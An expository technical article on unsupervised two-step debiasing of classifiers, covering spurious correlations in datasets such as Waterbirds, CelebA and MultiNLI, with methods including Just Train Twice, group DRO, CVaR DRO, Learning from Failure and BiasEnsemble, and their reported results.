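# Two-step debiasing without bias labels: estimating which training examples follow a bias, then reweighting

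## Dataset bias and the two-step way of removing it

In supervised machine learning, dataset bias is a correlation in the training data between the class label and a feature that is not part of what the label means. A classifier can reach high accuracy on such data by relying on that feature, but it then fails on examples where the correlation does not hold. Two-step debiasing methods aim to reduce this failure without needing labels for the misleading feature in the training set. First, a model estimates which training examples follow the correlation and which contradict it. A second round of training then uses this estimate to make the correlation less useful, most simply by giving more weight to the examples that contradict it.

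The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study the problem. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the images correctly. The images it misclassifies include just 56 waterbirds on land.

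Here the background is the bias attribute, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines dataset bias formally. For a label $y$ and a bias attribute $a_b$, a dataset is biased if $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, meaning that the attribute leaves almost no uncertainty about the label, and if some unintended decision rule can use the attribute. A training example is bias-aligned if that rule classifies it correctly, as with a gull over the ocean, and bias-conflicting if it does not, as with a gull in a bamboo forest. *BiaSwap* (Kim, Lee and Choo, 2021) uses the terms "bias-guiding" and "bias-contrary" instead, and papers on language data often speak of "minority examples".

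### Groups and the two training objectives

A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the bias attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, two of which are conflicting (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water). Worst-group accuracy is the model's test accuracy on the group where that accuracy is lowest.

The validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. This average estimates the model's accuracy on new data with the same skew as the training set. A model that classified by background alone would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

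Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For a model with parameters $\theta$, a loss $\ell$ and $n$ training examples, it minimises

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{\ell(x_1, y_1; \theta) + \dots + \ell(x_n, y_n; \theta)}{n}.$$

If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ examples of group $g$, the same objective reads $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$. Each group counts in proportion to its size, and waterbirds on land enter with a weight of 56/4,795, or about 1.2%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the weighted sum with a maximum:

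$$J_{\text{group DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

Group size does not affect the group DRO objective. In practice, the algorithm keeps one weight per group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales the model's updates by those weights. This requires the group $g_i$ of every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats group DRO as an oracle, an upper bound on what one might expect from methods that lack this information.

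Changing the objective does little on its own, though. A large network can fit every training image, and once the training loss is near zero for all groups, ERM and group DRO are both close to their optimum. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and got a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% with either objective. When they raised the $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights until the networks could no longer fit all the training data, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty gave 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM. So the oracle in this literature is group DRO with heavy regularisation or early stopping, which performs much better than group DRO alone.

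### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Part of the answer is that a network that has learned the background rule already has a low average loss, and only 5% of the examples train it away from that rule.

Nam and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the digit in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. Colour was the bias attribute. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, accuracy was 50.34%, compared with 96.41% for the same kind of classifier trained on unbiased data. They then swapped the roles, making colour the target and digit the bias attribute, and accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 100% without the bias. Colour and digit predict each other about equally well in this dataset, but colour is easier to learn. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and benign if it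 does not. They found the same asymmetry between objects and image corruptions in two versions of a second dataset.

The training curves fit this account. Under a malignant bias, the loss on aligned examples drops quickly to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rises at first and starts to fall only after the aligned loss is near zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable. Nam and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks trained with noisy labels fit common patterns before they fit examples with random labels.

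Waterbirds shows the same order of events at a coarser scale. After one pass through the data, the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to what predicting from the background alone would give. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its worst-group test accuracy had risen only to 60.0%. It had evidently fitted the rare images without learning to recognise the bird reliably.

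Many unsupervised methods use this early gap between aligned and conflicting examples, and their main assumption is that it exists. If the bias attribute is no easier to learn than the class, there is no particular reason to expect a first model to fail on the conflicting examples. The swapped experiments suggest that such a bias also does less damage, but each experiment uses synthetic data with one clean bias attribute.

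### What "unsupervised" leaves out and what it keeps

If every training example has a bias label, practitioners can use group DRO or simple rebalancing. But these labels are expensive. For a classifier to detect toxic online comments without penalising mentions of, say, a religion, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity in every comment, and to know beforehand that identity mentions are the problem.

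Some methods avoid the labels by assuming a type of bias. ReBias assumes that the shortcut is image texture and captures it with a deliberately limited network. This can reduce accuracy when the assumption is wrong. On BAR, a set of action photographs where the shortcut is the place, Kim and colleagues measured 39.29% accuracy for ReBias on images that conflict with this shortcut, compared with 49.59% for ordinary training.

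Unsupervised debiasing does not require bias labels in the training set or assume a particular type of bias. The term "unsupervised" is slightly misleading, since these methods still use class labels, and many also use a small validation set with group labels to choose their settings. They also require some human judgement at the start. Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes the bias is of a kind that networks learn early, which they describe as yes-or-no knowledge. They also assume that the training set contains some examples that conflict with the bias.

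### Two steps or one joint run

The first step trains an identification model, used only to find which examples follow the bias. The method uses this model's mistakes, confidence or internal features to give each training example a pseudo-label, which estimates either whether the example is aligned or conflicting, or its value on the bias attribute. The second step trains the final model with these pseudo-labels in place of true bias labels. It can repeat the examples flagged as conflicting, as Just Train Twice does, fine-tune on them, run group DRO on the estimated groups, or generate new conflicting images, as BiaSwap does.

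End-to-end methods do not separate the two steps. In Learning from Failure, a biased and a debiased network train together on the same batches, and the current losses of both determine each example's weight in the debiased network's training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the two arrangements as variants of one idea, in which the final model has to differ from an intentionally biased one. The biased model is trained either beforehand or at the same time.

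In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) train one kind of biased model and use it both to produce pseudo-labels for group DRO and to supply losses while the final model trains. The two families of methods can therefore share the same kind of identification model. They differ in whether the split of the training examples stays fixed while the final model trains.

A person can look through a fixed split, check it against true groups where those are known, and use it with any training algorithm, but a wrong entry stays wrong for the whole second run. Joint training can revise the example weights as it goes. However, both networks then change at once, and Liu and colleagues hold that interleaved updates generally destabilise training. Both approaches need the biased model to do badly on examples that conflict with the bias, but Ciranni and colleagues stress that networks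 tend to memorise those few examples within very few epochs, after which their losses no longer stand out.

### First uses on language data

The two-step idea was developed early on in work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual training data, sentence pairs that share many words are mostly entailments, and models learn to rely on this overlap. Several methods from 2019 countered this with a biased model built by hand, such as a linear classifier with word overlap among its inputs, so the researcher had to know the shortcut beforehand.

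Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, dropped that requirement. They trained a shallow bag-of-words model for five epochs and recorded which examples it classified correctly after each one. An example counts as forgettable if the model gets it right at some point and wrong later, or never gets it right. On MNLI (also called MultiNLI), 63,390 of the 392,703 training pairs were forgettable. Among all training pairs, the average word overlap (measured by the Jaccard index, the share of words in common) was higher for entailments than for other pairs, 0.33 against 0.22. Among the forgettable pairs it was lower for entailments, 0.26 against 0.30. The forgettable pairs also lacked the usual link between negation words and contradiction. Words such as "not" and "never" occurred in 31.5% of all contradictions and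 10.4% of other pairs, but in 9.9% of forgettable contradictions and 11.5% of other forgettable pairs. The procedure used no information about either bias.

For the second step, they fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, for three epochs on all the data and then for three more on only the forgettable examples, at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is useless for predicting the label, rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. A control run that used equally many random examples reached only 63.6% on HANS, so the gain came from the choice of examples, not the extra training. Using BERT's own forgettable examples instead of the shallow model's gave a smaller gain on HANS, to 68.9%, which was early evidence suggesting that the identification model should be weak.

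*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) also addresses language understanding. Liu and colleagues consider its method, the forgettable-examples method and Learning from Failure to be among the methods most closely related to Just Train Twice, since each uses a first model's performance to help train a second.

### The test sets

Eight datasets carry most of the evidence on these methods.

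| Dataset | Class label | Bias attribute | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 images; smallest group 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | 162,770 celebrity faces; smallest group 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 sentence pairs; smallest group 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
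| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic | Mention of any of eight demographic identities | Online comments in 16 overlapping groups |
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | Handwritten digits, usually 95% to 99.5% aligned |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of image corruption, such as fog or pixelation | Small photographs, usually 95% to 99.5% aligned |
| bFFHQ | Young (10–29) or old (40–59) | Gender | 19,200 faces, 99% aligned (young women, old men) |
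| BAR | One of six actions | Place | Action photographs, all with the typical place for the action |

Researchers mostly report worst-group accuracy on the first four datasets. On the other four, they mostly report accuracy either on an unbiased test set, where class and bias attribute are unrelated, or on conflicting examples only. These measures are less strict than worst-group accuracy because an average over many groups can hide very low accuracy on one of them.

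BAR is unusual because its conflicting images appear only in the test set. A method that splits the training data can at most separate scenes by how typical they are, for example climbers against open sky from climbers on brown rock.

Synthetic datasets with the same name also differ between papers. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, *Learning from Failure* uses two sets of corruptions, while *BiaSwap* uses its own selection and a different network. When 99.5% of the training examples are aligned with the bias, ordinary training scores about 17% to 18% on the unbiased test set in *Learning from Failure* and 23.12% in *BiaSwap*. Differences in set-up alone can produce a gap of that size, so comparisons are safest within a single paper.

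## Just Train Twice from start to finish

Just Train Twice (JTT) consists of two ordinary training runs. The first run passes only a list of training examples to the second, so we can work out how the list affects each group by counting examples.

### The algorithm

Liu and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Train an identification model with ERM on the whole training set for $T$ epochs (passes through the data), then stop.
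2. Apply this model to the same training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples form the error set $E$.
3. Repeat each member of $E$ in the training data until it appears $\lambda$ times.
4. Train the final model with ERM on the enlarged data.

If $\hat f_{\text{id}}$ is the identification model, the error set and the objective of the second run are

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\},$$

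$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \lambda \ \text{ if } (x_i, y_i) \in E, \quad \text{otherwise } w_i = 1.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is equivalent to ERM, apart from a constant factor. Examples outside the error set keep a weight of one, so the final model still trains on all the data. Liu and colleagues use group labels only on the validation set, to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate, the regularisation and the stopping epoch.

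The first run has to end before the model memorises the conflicting examples and stops misclassifying them. How long that takes varies widely between datasets, as the chosen settings show.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | BERT | BERT |
| Epochs in the first run, $T$ | 60 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Upweight factor, $\lambda$ | 100 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
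| Maximum epochs in the second run | 300 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 1 | 0.1 | none | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 32 | 16 |

Both runs start from pretrained weights. For images, the model is ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. On the image datasets, the two runs differ only in length and in the repeated examples. On the text datasets, Liu and colleagues also let the two runs use different optimisers. The best combination was plain stochastic gradient descent for the first model and AdamW, the usual choice for BERT, for the second.

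The regularisation penalties on the image datasets are large. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty, taken from the group DRO experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, ERM did best with the weakest penalty (0.0001), while JTT and group DRO did best with the strongest, so both depend on heavy regularisation here. The penalty also affects the first run. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds with the strongest penalty and its paired learning rate, training accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7%. That helps explain why an identification model can still misclassify most of the waterbirds on land after 60 epochs.

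The search tried only 40, 50 and 60 for $T$ on Waterbirds, 1 and 2 for $T$ on the other datasets, and 4, 5 and 6 for $\lambda$ on the text datasets. The selected $\lambda$ was 6 on both text datasets, so a larger factor might have done better.

The sample commands that Liu and colleagues published with their code differ slightly from the paper. They set $\lambda$ to 4 for MultiNLI instead of the paper's 6, and train for three epochs on CivilComments instead of five. On Waterbirds, they train the first model for the full 300 epochs and then build the error set from epoch 60, so one can try another value of $T$ without retraining the first model.

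### The Waterbirds error set in counts

To see which images JTT repeats, Liu and colleagues compared the error set with the true groups, which the method never uses. They define the worst group as the one where ERM has the lowest test accuracy. On Waterbirds, this group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data. The error set contained 87.5% of this group (recall), and the group made up 19.1% of the error set (precision).

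These rates can be used to estimate the size of the error set, although the paper does not report the counts below. There are 56 waterbirds on land, so a recall of 87.5% means the first model misclassified 49 of them. If those 49 images are 19.1% of the error set, the whole set has about $49 / 0.191 \approx 257$ images, or 5% of the training data.

Liu and colleagues also report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Together with the group sizes, this gives the number of examples from each group in the error set. For landbirds on water, that number is $257 \times 6.97 \times 184 / 4{,}795 \approx 69$. Two later papers on spurious correlations, *SAGE* (2026) and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), list the same four group sizes.

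| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set (arithmetic) | Share of weight, first run | Share of weight, second run (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 73.0% | 13% |

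The counts add up to 258 because of rounding. The last count is the least certain, since an enrichment that rounds to 0.02 could come from three, four or five images.

The error set is a mediocre list of bias-conflicting images. It contains about 118 of the 240 conflicting images, a recall of 49%, and these make up only 46% of the set. The largest group in it is waterbirds on water, which follow the bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is due to label imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and an uncertain model therefore tends to predict "landbird". By these counts, waterbirds on either background make up just over 70% of the error set.

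The right-hand columns of the table show why such a list can still work. With $\lambda = 100$, the 257 images in the error set carry about 85% of the total weight in the second run. A rule that looks only at the background classified 95% of the original training set correctly, but it scores only about 61% on the weighted data, less than the 64% from always answering "waterbird". Among images with a land background, waterbirds now outweigh landbirds, so land is no longer evidence for a landbird. The aligned waterbirds in the error set also help by raising the weight of the rare class. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

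The repetition also makes each epoch of the second run roughly six times as long, because the enlarged training set has about 30,000 entries instead of 4,795.

### Results in 2021

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM and with the group DRO oracle. They chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The last column of the table is JTT's gain over ERM divided by group DRO's gain over ERM.

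| Dataset | ERM, worst group | JTT, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | JTT, average | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 95% |

JTT also had higher worst-group accuracy than Learning from Failure on all four datasets, by between 2.4 points (MultiNLI) and 10.5 points (CivilComments). JTT's largest gain over ERM was on CelebA. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, according to *SAGE*, so the accuracies correspond to 85 correct answers for ERM, 146 for JTT and 160 for group DRO.

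ERM has higher worst-group accuracy in this table than after full training in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues (60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA), partly because Liu and colleagues stopped every method at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Choosing that epoch requires group labels on the validation set, so ERM without any group labels would be a weaker baseline than the one in the table.

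Across the datasets, JTT's average accuracy was a mean of 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset. The largest loss was on CelebA, where JTT fell 7.6 points below ERM, while group DRO fell only 2.7. Some loss is expected, because average accuracy depends most on the groups to which JTT gives less relative weight in training. But the gap between JTT and group DRO on CelebA suggests that part of the loss comes from JTT's inexact split of the training examples.

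The paper's headline result is that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. This figure is the mean of four results that range from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, but it is 73% in Liu and colleagues' conference slides and 85% in the abstract of the official proceedings. The slides also list worst-group accuracies of 86.0% for JTT on Waterbirds and 59.4% for ERM on CivilComments. The baselines changed more between versions than JTT did. For example, the worst-group accuracy of Learning from Failure on CelebA is 70.6% in the slides and 77.2% in the paper. A difference of a few points between two methods in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

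Group DRO is also a stronger comparison on some datasets than on others. For Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues took the group DRO results from Sagawa and colleagues, who had used a correction for small groups. The correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune, so that training pushes the loss of small groups lower. On Waterbirds this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues trained group DRO themselves without the correction. They also gave it only four groups (toxic or not, any identity mentioned or none), because it cannot handle the 16 overlapping groups on which they measured worst-group accuracy. Both differences made it easier for Just Train Twice to close 95% of the gap to group DRO on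 CivilComments.

### Why the gains differ between datasets

The error sets of the other three datasets explain much of the pattern. On CivilComments, all eight groups of toxic comments have almost the same enrichment, between 8.48 and 8.58, while all eight non-toxic groups are below 0.1. The error set contained 96.9% of the worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians. Equal enrichment implies nearly equal recall, so the first model must have misclassified about 96% of the toxic comments that mention any of the identities, which means it predicted "non-toxic" for nearly every comment.

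The second run on CivilComments then effectively gives toxic comments more weight, whatever identity they mention. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing, which needs only class labels and one training run, reaches a worst-group accuracy comparable to group DRO's on this dataset. The CivilComments result, the best of the four, therefore provides the least evidence about finding a hidden bias.

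CelebA lies in between. The error set had a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 9.4% for blond men, which implies that it contained about 14,000 faces. By the same arithmetic as for Waterbirds, about three quarters of them are blond women, who follow the bias. Blond people make up about 85% of the error set but only 15% of the training data.

The division into aligned and conflicting examples also fits CelebA less well than Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues count women without blond hair as conflicting, yet they are the largest group in the training set, with 71,629 images. ERM classifies 95.1% of them correctly, and hardly any end up in the error set (enrichment 0.01). Blond men, the group that needs help, conflict with the bias and also belong to the rare class, so an error set made up mostly of that class will include them.

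On MultiNLI the first model separated the groups poorly. The worst group, neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, made up 2.2% of the error set compared with 1.0% of the training data. With recall at 67.1%, this implies that the error set contains about 30% of all training pairs, or some 60,000. Because the error set is so large, repeating its examples six times raises the worst group's share of the total weight only from 1.0% to about 1.7%, compared with a rise from 1.2% to 16% on Waterbirds. The most clearly underrepresented group in the error set is contradictions with a negation word (enrichment 0.19), as one would expect from a model that has learned to associate negation with contradiction. But the other errors are spread widely, and many probably have nothing to do with negation.

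### How CVaR DRO differs

An older family of methods also gives more weight to examples with high loss, and also needs no group labels for training. Liu and colleagues used one of them as a baseline, in an implementation adapted from *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) by Levy, Carmon and colleagues. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the loss, which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples. As an optimisation problem, the objective is

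$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad q_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1, \quad q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The weights $q_i$ form a probability distribution over the training examples. No example may have weight above $1/(\alpha n)$, so the maximum spreads the weight evenly over the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss and gives the rest zero. With $\alpha = 1$, every example has weight $1/n$, which is ERM. On Waterbirds the best value was $\alpha = 0.2$, so at any moment the method trains on the 959 images with the highest loss.

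Group DRO also minimises a worst case, but only over predefined groups. CVaR DRO guards against every subset of size $\alpha n$, including subsets of blurred or mislabelled images that correspond to no meaningful group. Sagawa and colleagues use predefined groups partly because very general worst cases can produce overly pessimistic models, optimised for implausible test data.

JTT and CVaR DRO have similar formulations but differ in how they choose and weight examples during training. JTT determines its error set once, with a separate model, and keeps the remaining examples at weight one. CVaR DRO selects examples again at every step, by their loss under the model being trained, and gives the rest zero weight. An example that the model has just learned therefore drops out of the selection and has no influence until its loss rises again.

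CVaR DRO improved little on ERM except on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues also tracked which examples it selected during training. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected images oscillated between 1% and 10%, compared with a constant 19% for JTT. At some points CVaR DRO selected as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

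On CelebA, the weakness was instead that the selection missed most blond men. The best $\alpha$ was 0.00852, exactly the share of blond men in the training data, so the selection contained 1,387 faces. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of it than of JTT's error set, but it included only 13% of the blond men in the training data, while JTT's error set included nearly 95%. On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the selected examples shrank steadily as training went on.

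### Recomputing the error set during training

If constant reselection limits CVaR DRO's accuracy, then making JTT reselect its error set during training should lower JTT's accuracy too. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds. They trained the identification model for 50 epochs and started the second run as usual, but after every $K$ epochs they replaced the error set with the final model's current mistakes. They retuned all other settings for each $K$.

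| Error set recomputed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| Every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Frequent updates clearly hurt JTT, which did slightly worse than plain ERM on the worst group when the error set was updated every 20 epochs. A plausible explanation is that once the final model learns the repeated images, they leave the error set, are no longer upweighted by a factor of 100, and become easy to forget again. Liu and colleagues did not test this and list the cause as an open question.

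Liu and colleagues conclude that holding the error set fixed appears to be critical for JTT, at least on Waterbirds. Their results support a narrower claim, because updating the set every 30 epochs did no harm, and updating it every 50 epochs gave the highest worst-group accuracy in the table, 1.9 points above the fixed set. That lead is too small to show that occasional updates help. The smallest test groups on Waterbirds have 642 images, so 1.9 points is about 12 images, and the paper reports a single figure for each setting. The standard run also trained its identification model for 60 epochs instead of 50. A rare update could still be useful, since the original error set misses about 115 of the 184 landbirds on water, and a later set could include those that the final model still gets wrong.

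## Splitting the data by what a biased model gets wrong

An identification model's mistakes indicate which examples are bias-conflicting only after it has learned the bias and before it has memorised the exceptions. Liu and colleagues varied the length of Just Train Twice's first run, $T$, from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 and fell on both sides of that range. They attributed the drop to less informative error sets. Presumably the model still misclassifies many ordinary images at 20 epochs because it has not learned them yet, while at 100 epochs it has started to fit the waterbirds on land.

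The chosen length for the first run was 60 epochs on Waterbirds and 1 on CelebA. Much of this gap reflects dataset size, since one epoch takes about 75 updates on Waterbirds and 1,270 on CelebA. But even in updates, the first run was about three and a half times as long on Waterbirds, so a good length for one dataset does not carry over to another.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, measured how many conflicting examples can be found when the first model is trained to the end. They scored each training example by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the example's own class label (BiaSwap uses the same kind of score). They trained an ordinary model on a version of Colored MNIST with 98% aligned digits and set the score threshold so that about 91% of the flagged digits were truly conflicting.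 At that threshold, they found only 0.8% of the conflicting digits, or about ten out of 1,200.

### A loss that favours easy examples

Learning from Failure changes the first model's loss instead of stopping it early. Nam and colleagues train their biased network with generalised cross-entropy (GCE), which Zhang and Sabuncu had proposed in 2018 for data with noisy labels. If $p$ is again the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class, the loss is

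$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q < 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log p$. The gradient of cross-entropy is $-\nabla_\theta\, p / p$ and that of GCE is $-p^{q-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{GCE}} = p^q\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{CE}}.$$

GCE therefore multiplies each example's usual gradient by $p^q$, which is close to one for examples the model confidently gets right and small for those it gets wrong. Suppose $q = 0.5$, and the model assigns $p = 0.81$ to an aligned image and $p = 0.01$ to a conflicting one. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the labelled class's output has size $1 - p$, which is 0.19 for the aligned image and 0.99 for the conflicting one, so the conflicting image has about five times as much influence on the update. GCE multiplies these values by 0.9 and 0.1, giving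 0.17 and 0.10, so the aligned image has more influence. Because networks learn a malignant bias early, the first examples to reach a high $p$ are mostly aligned, and GCE then strengthens whatever the network learned from them.

The same arithmetic shows why GCE only delays memorisation. Once the network assigns $p = 0.999$ to the aligned images, their gradients shrink to about 0.001 each, while a conflicting image at $p = 0.01$ still contributes 0.10. With 99 aligned images for every conflicting one, the two groups then have about equal total influence, and the network begins to fit the conflicting images.

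The debiased network $f_D$ uses ordinary cross-entropy. Its own loss and that of the biased network $f_B$ give each example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{CE}}(f_B(x), y)}{\ell_{\text{CE}}(f_B(x), y) + \ell_{\text{CE}}(f_D(x), y)}.$$

For example, if the biased network has a loss of 3 on a gull in a forest and the debiased network has a loss of 0.5, the image gets a weight of 0.86. If the biased network's loss on a gull over the ocean is 0.05 and the debiased network's is again 0.5, that image gets a weight of 0.09. But if the biased network memorises the gull in the forest and its loss on that image drops to 0.05, the image's weight also falls to 0.09.

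Zhao and colleagues compared Learning from Failure with several other methods, using identical networks and training schedules. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned digits, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 45.4% to 73.2%. On a version of CelebA with classes of equal size and 99% aligned faces, it raised average accuracy over the four groups from 77.4% to 84.4%. These figures come from each run's best epoch on the test set, which nobody could identify in practice. At the last epoch, Learning from Failure scored 61.0% on CelebA, ten points below ordinary training. The biased network may have gradually memorised the conflicting faces, although other instabilities of joint training could also have caused the decline.

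The setting $q$ matters too. Liu and colleagues tuned it to 0.5 on Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments. The last value makes GCE practically the same as cross-entropy, and Learning from Failure improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by only 1.4 points over ERM.

### Removing suspected conflicting examples first

In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) checked how biased the GCE network in Learning from Failure is. They used bFFHQ, where gender predicts whether a face is young or old, and tested the network only on faces that conflict with this pattern. A network that relied on gender alone would get them all wrong, but the GCE network classified 55.8% correctly. It had therefore learned a good deal about age from a training set in which only 192 of 19,200 faces conflict with the bias.

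They then used the true bias labels to remove conflicting examples from the biased network's training set, while the debiased network still trained on everything. With an ordinary cross-entropy loss and all 192 conflicting faces left in, the debiased network's accuracy on conflicting test faces was 62.1%. Keeping 60% of the conflicting training faces raised it to 74.0%. Keeping 20% raised it to 79.4%, so removing about 150 images, or 0.8% of the biased network's training set, improved accuracy by 17 percentage points. When they also removed aligned faces, accuracy fell again, to 69.1% with a fifth of those left, because the biased network had too few examples to learn the bias.

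BiasEnsemble, the method that Lee and colleagues built on this finding, does the removal without bias labels:

1. Train five networks with GCE from different random starting points, for only 1,000 updates each.
2. Let each network mark a training example as aligned if it assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to the labelled class, and as conflicting otherwise.
3. Discard every example that at least three of the five networks mark as conflicting.
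4. Train the biased network on the remaining examples, and the debiased network on the full training set with the usual weights of Learning from Failure.

The biased network never trains on the discarded examples but still computes a loss for them, so they can receive high weights when the debiased network is trained. The table shows results for training sets with about 1% conflicting examples. In Dogs & Cats, the bias attribute is the animal's colour. For BAR, Lee and colleagues added 14 conflicting images to the training set because the original has none.

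| Dataset | Aligned examples kept | Conflicting examples kept | Accuracy, Learning from Failure | Accuracy with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.4% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| bFFHQ | 92.2% | 24.4% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.6% | 9.5% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| BAR | 98.4% | 51.4% | 70.2% | 73.4% |

The filter works almost perfectly on coloured digits but poorly on BAR, where it lets through about seven of the 14 conflicting images. As in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the accuracies are the best each run reached on its test set. They are averaged over five runs. The gains on bFFHQ and Dogs & Cats are much larger than the variation between runs.

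BiasEnsemble also helps when the bias is milder. On bFFHQ with 5% conflicting faces, ordinary training scored 82.9% and Learning from Failure scored 79.8%. Adding BiasEnsemble raised Learning from Failure to 85.5%. On Colored MNIST with 5% conflicting digits, BiasEnsemble added only 0.4 points.

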